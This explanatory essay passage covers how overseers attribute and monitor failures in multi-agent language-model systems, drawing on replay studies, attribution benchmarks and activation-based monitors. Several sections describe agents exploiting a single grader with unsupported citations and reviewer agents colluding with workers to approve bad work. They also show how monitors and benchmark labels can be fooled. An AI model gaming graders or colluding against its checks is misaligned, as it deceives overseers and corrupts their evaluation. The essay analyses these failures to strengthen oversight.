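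Part of the difficulty was that Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not everything it had read, such as its role prompt and the messages it received. Without an agent's inputs, an investigator can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or passed on a teammate's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the culprit from these records.

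Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete records. Most come from two multi-agent systems, and the other 44 come from a single agent made up of several modules. The investigating model did much better when it could look up what each agent had received:

| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
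| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| The complete record, and the ability to rerun the system from a chosen step | 67% | 33% |

*Source: Chen and colleagues.*

The strongest models in these tests included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, so current models would probably score higher. But early mistakes may still be hard to find. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator leads a fixed team, the investigator found the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, just as a tackle can come a hundred steps before the goal it leads to.

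People also disagree about what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues blame the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. But if a later agent was supposed to catch the error and missed it, they blame that agent. By this rule, a goalkeeper who lets in a weak shot takes the blame even if a defender gave the ball away. Experts who labelled the failures independently had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

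*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disagreements over labels by creating failures with a known cause. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the data set keeps only the runs that the injected error caused to fail. This produced 12,326 failures, far more than people could label by hand.

But the injected errors leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple trained classifier, reading one step's reasoning at a time, picked the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from the two systems that record reasoning. In one of these systems, the agent recorded no reasoning after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, without such training, was right 58.8% of the time. These clues may help explain why *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly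 saturated on the benchmark's single-agent runs. A model could score high by learning to spot the injection, much as a football team can beat the built-in bot without learning to defend.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found an even simpler shortcut. Always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right for 67 to 96% of the failures they studied. The rule did this well mostly because of how people had written the labels. For failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replay, it did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule, not just its raw accuracy.

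### What replaying a run adds

In TraceElephant, rerunning the system raised step accuracy by only three percentage points and agent accuracy by less than one. The investigator used the reruns to check a few suspects it had already chosen, so it could still miss the real cause if that wasn't among them.

A more thorough method works like the value function in football. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run. The share of attempts that succeed from each point estimates its value, and the decisive step is where the value drops most clearly. In one run of 51 steps, the agent began with a 31% chance of success. Step 12 was decisive, although the agent didn't change any code until step 31 and gave no explicit sign of failure until step 35. An overseer who started reading there would have started 23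 steps too late.

Across 47 failed runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. But in some runs the value fell gradually, so no single step deserved most of the blame.

Locating the decisive step in that 51-step run took 248 restarts. If each restart used as many tokens as an average session in Anthropic's search, explaining one session would take about 56 million tokens, a quarter of what the whole search used. Restarts from late in a run would use fewer tokens, but an overseer would still need too many to do this for every session.

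Replay also needs a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restarted failed runs from random steps without correcting anything, and 28% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator who changed something and saw the agent succeed might therefore take credit for luck. They measure a correction by its *causal repair*:

repair = (success rate after the correction) − (success rate after repeating the original action)

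Each success rate comes from five continuations. In one example, an agent at an online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 investigating models rewrote the email so that all five continuations succeeded. Only one of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original action, so their repair was 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed. Three of five had succeeded with the original refund, so its repair was −60 points.

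Over 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51 points, but chance could explain the difference between any two of the 13 models. When Canale and Soulis instead scored the models by how often each chose the same step as most of the others, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to first. An investigator can therefore agree with most others about where a run went wrong and still be worse at fixing it.

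All these runs involved single agents. In a team, replay has the same weakness as difference rewards. If two agents each supply a wrong fact, correcting either one alone still leaves a wrong report, so neither gets the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a method for estimating Shapley values, which would split the blame between them, but tests it only on synthetic data with known causes.

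Some failures contain no wrong action to correct. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures of agents in simulated airline and retail customer service, looking for a step that made the task impossible to complete, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Such omissions are harder to trace than mistakes, just as a lazy footballer is harder to notice than one who scores an own goal.

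Replay may be more useful for training models to investigate failures than for examining every failure. *AgenTracer* used replay and injected errors to label failures of language-model teams, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on them. The model outperformed much larger ones by up to 18% on Who&When, whose failures arose naturally, so clues left by injection can't explain the whole improvement. Its feedback also improved the results of existing teams by 5 to 14%, which is better evidence of its value than agreement with labels.

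### Judging the team as a whole

Naming a culprit doesn't help much when the fault lies in how agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six human annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- **System design.** Agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, or don't know when to stop.
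- **Misalignment between agents.** Agents ignore one another's messages, wander off the task, or fail to ask when something is unclear.
- **Task verification.** Nobody checks the result properly, or a checker approves work after looking only at its surface.

The second group is the hardest to find by testing agents one at a time. If one agent leaves out a detail and another doesn't ask for it, each may have followed its own instructions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every component therefore can't replace checking the whole system, and that overseers should also check the handoffs between agents.

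*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one team, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

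A chain of agents can go wrong even when every member reasons correctly. Suppose the first agent thinks an event has a 50% chance, then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen. It correctly raises its estimate to 75%. The second agent treats this estimate as fresh evidence of the same strength and reaches 90%. The third does the same and reaches 96%, so the chain has now counted one piece of evidence three times. Each agent would still pass a separate test in which the reports it received really were independent.

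A team can do well in testing by relying on a shared trick. Ten football players who learned the offside trap together had an excellent record against the bot. A good team result is therefore convincing only if the test would also detect such a trick. The result also may not hold for another team trained by the same method. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that such teams can settle into different patterns of collaboration, partly by chance, so the researchers repeated their tests with three separate training runs.

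*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of how groups of agents can fail, recommends testing agents together. It points out that developers mostly build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will increasingly interact. The examples above support this advice, but they are case studies and don't show how often good individual agents make a bad team. To measure that, researchers could test many agents separately, form teams from those that pass, and count how many teams fail on tasks their members could handle alone.

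### Are the agents doing their assigned jobs?

Anthropic's search relied on reviewers, but a reviewer that approved everything could leave a record that looked like good teamwork, with a polite comment on each task. Football researchers found out what their players were actually doing by changing the situation, and overseers can test language agents the same way.

An overseer could test a role by setting up a situation in which it should make a difference, as DeepMind's researchers did to test passing. For example, the overseer could plant errors in 50 of 100 tasks before a reviewer checks them. A reviewer that rejects 40 of the faulty tasks and 5 of the sound ones is doing its job, but one that rejects 6 faulty tasks and 5 sound ones isn't, however thoughtful its comments look. The planted errors should resemble real ones, or the overseer will repeat the mistake in Who&When Pro and test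 whether the reviewer can recognise planted errors rather than real ones.

The overseer could also replace the reviewer with a program that approves everything and compare the final reports. If the reports get worse, the reviewer was useful. If they stay the same, the reviewer may still have been working well, because there may have been few errors to catch or another agent may have caught them later. Planting errors would help the overseer tell these cases apart.

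The overseer can also change one input and see whether an agent's decision changes. DeepMind's researchers moved the ball to measure its influence. This test is harder with language agents, because their answers vary even when the input stays the same. Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failures twice, and it chose the same step only 74% of the time with an identical prompt and 71% with a reworded one. So if an overseer alters a message and the agent decides differently, the alteration may not be the cause. To find out, the overseer needs to compare how often decisions change when the message changes with how often they change when it doesn't.

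Canale and Soulis also tested five supervising models on 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. Each supervisor could replace one action per run, just before an irreversible step such as a refund, without knowing how the run would end. Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the failing runs and on between one and eight of the 25 successful ones.

The supervisors could have achieved this by recognising which agent was working. All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while a stronger agent had produced 18 of the 25 successes. So Canale and Soulis added more successful runs by the weaker agents. If the supervisors were judging runs by their author, they should have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes than on the stronger agent's, but they raised fewer (8% compared with 18%). This is a good example of a role test because it changed the one thing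 that could have made it easy for the supervisors to look competent.

A model that can explain failures won't necessarily make a good supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45 points when it examined failed runs afterwards, but only 31 points when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them. An overseer who wants a live reviewer should therefore test it on live work.

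Researchers have tried these methods on simulated footballers and single language agents, but there is much less evidence from large teams of language models. The closest evidence is the influence test that Zhang and colleagues used on pairs of mathematics agents. In a team of hundreds, changing one agent's message could affect agents that never saw it, through several intermediaries, and the effect of any one message might be too small to measure.

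### Making a joint exploit unprofitable

Song's footballers kept using the offside trap for as long as it worked against the bot. A team of language-model agents can do the same to an automatic grader. If one grader scores all the work and the agents learn from its scores, they can earn reward by exploiting any weakness it has.

Varying the graders can make an exploit unprofitable. Suppose honest work has a 70% chance of passing any grader. A trick, such as citing impressive sources that don't support the claim, passes grader A 95% of the time and other graders 20% of the time. If p is the share of work that goes to grader A, the trick passes with probability

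0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

The trick's pass rate is higher than 0.70 only if p, the share of work that A grades, is more than two thirds. If A and one other grader are used equally often, the trick passes 57.5% of the time, and honest work does better. Adding a second grader helps only if it doesn't share A's weakness. Two copies of one model with different prompts may well share it, just as two football teams can inherit the same habit of leaving their goal open.

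Varied graders may not be enough if the agents have already learned the trick. When the agents first try to do the work properly, they may score badly until they learn how, as Song's footballers did when they first tried to defend. The overseer may therefore have to start some teams from scratch.

Rewards within the team matter too. If a worker and its reviewer both receive 1 when the reviewer approves a task, the reviewer gains nothing by rejecting bad work. Coordination between them to pass bad work would be collusion, because the reviewer is there to check the worker. Now suppose an overseer audits a share q of approved tasks and gives the reviewer −9 for approving a bad one. If rejecting work is worth 0, approving bad work is worth

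(1 − q) × 1 − 9q = 1 − 10q

so it stops paying once the overseer audits more than 10% of approvals. A reviewer that rejected everything would also avoid the penalty, so the overseer would have to audit some rejections as well. A bigger penalty would allow fewer audits, but it would also make the reviewer more cautious about good work.

Hammond and colleagues suggest scaling up methods in which agents give each other incentives. Football gives a reason for some caution, because players who could award one another bonuses without giving anything up would gain by trading them, whatever happened in the match. In the closest test with language models, Li and colleagues had two agents rate themselves and each other, and the benefit was small at best.

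The evidence for using varied test partners is stronger, but it comes mainly from games. Song's footballers gave up the offside trap after facing more varied opponents, although other changes to their training may have been responsible. None of the language-model studies here compares a team trained with one grader against the same team trained with several. That experiment would be fairly cheap to run, but people or a reliable program would need to check the final work independently of the graders.

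### Where overseers have a harder job

A football match ends with a score that everyone accepts. Anthropic's search found an enzyme system whose function nobody yet knows, so the value of the discovery may not be clear for years. In the meantime, an overseer would have to score something else, such as the number of promising reports. That is a shaping reward, and agents rewarded for reports might produce needless ones, just as footballers rewarded for passing made needless passes.

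Missed discoveries would be even harder to score. Researchers can trace a successful report back to the session that produced it, but another agent that overlooked an equally interesting enzyme would have filed no report, so nobody would know there was anything to trace.

Complete records are also less common outside football. A simulator holds the position of every player at every step, whereas agents that work for different people or companies may keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures in such teams, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs, or delegating a task and not using the result. The paper also finds that some of Cemri's categories, such as a lost conversation history, require a shared process, so they don't apply when each agent keeps its own context.

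Simulated football matches are easy to replay because they have no consequences beyond the simulator. Canale and Soulis could make exact replays of their agents' work because they had built the shop themselves, and their software checked that every earlier result matched before it changed anything. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the question of whether a replay reproduces earlier results from whether it identifies the right cause, so an overseer has to check both. Even a faithful restart can mislead if later events differ for unrelated reasons, which *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives as one reason not to rerun the full task.

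DeepMind could rate its agents by averaging their results over many matches with different partners. A session in Anthropic's search may have lasted only minutes, which leaves little to average. But all the sessions ran on one model, so an overseer could average over every session that had the same job. That would show whether reviewers as a group were catching errors, even if no single reviewer had worked long enough to be judged alone.

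### Can overseers rely on what agents write?

Unlike simulated footballers, which don't explain their moves, language agents write down much of what they do. An overseer might hope to read their messages instead of running experiments.

Anthropic's search shows how useful agents' transcripts can be. One agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern in a stretch of DNA "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature. In their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used the transcripts to establish how the agents had found the enzyme system. The researchers also looked inside the model and found signals that respond to repeated DNA, which is evidence for the agent's account beyond what it wrote.

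Messages are less helpful when an agent fails without noticing or admitting it. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model with 24 billion parameters to judge 660 customer-service runs from their transcripts. It called 99% of them failures. In fact 596 were failures, so calling every run a failure would have been right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore used AUROC to check whether the judge was more confident about the real failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The judge's AUROC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

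A method that looked inside the agent did better. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes before it acts, and measured how far they were from the average in successful runs:

distance = √[average of ((h − μ)/σ)²]

Here h is one of these numbers, μ is its average in successful runs and σ is its usual spread. The formula averages over all the numbers recorded at a step, and a run's score is its largest distance at any step. This score reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a method that compared each run's text with the text of successful runs reached 0.55.

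The text method's score also depended on which model played the customer. It scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with another model, while the internal method scored about 0.8 with both. In a team, most of what an agent reads comes from other agents, so a monitor that works on one team's messages may not work on another's.

A stronger judge would probably do better than this one, though perhaps not by enough. Advani (2026), cited by Naagarajan and Streif, tried five judges with five prompts each on a related set of tasks, and none scored above 0.65. Internal monitoring also has limits. It requires access to the model's activations, which an overseer of another company's agents usually won't have, and its score fell to 0.62 for failures with no tool errors.

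Any monitor's alarms are also less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions fail, and a monitor catches half of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the 980 good sessions. It flags 10 real failures and 98 good sessions, so about nine in ten alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that people should use such a monitor to choose which runs to review first, not to replace their review.
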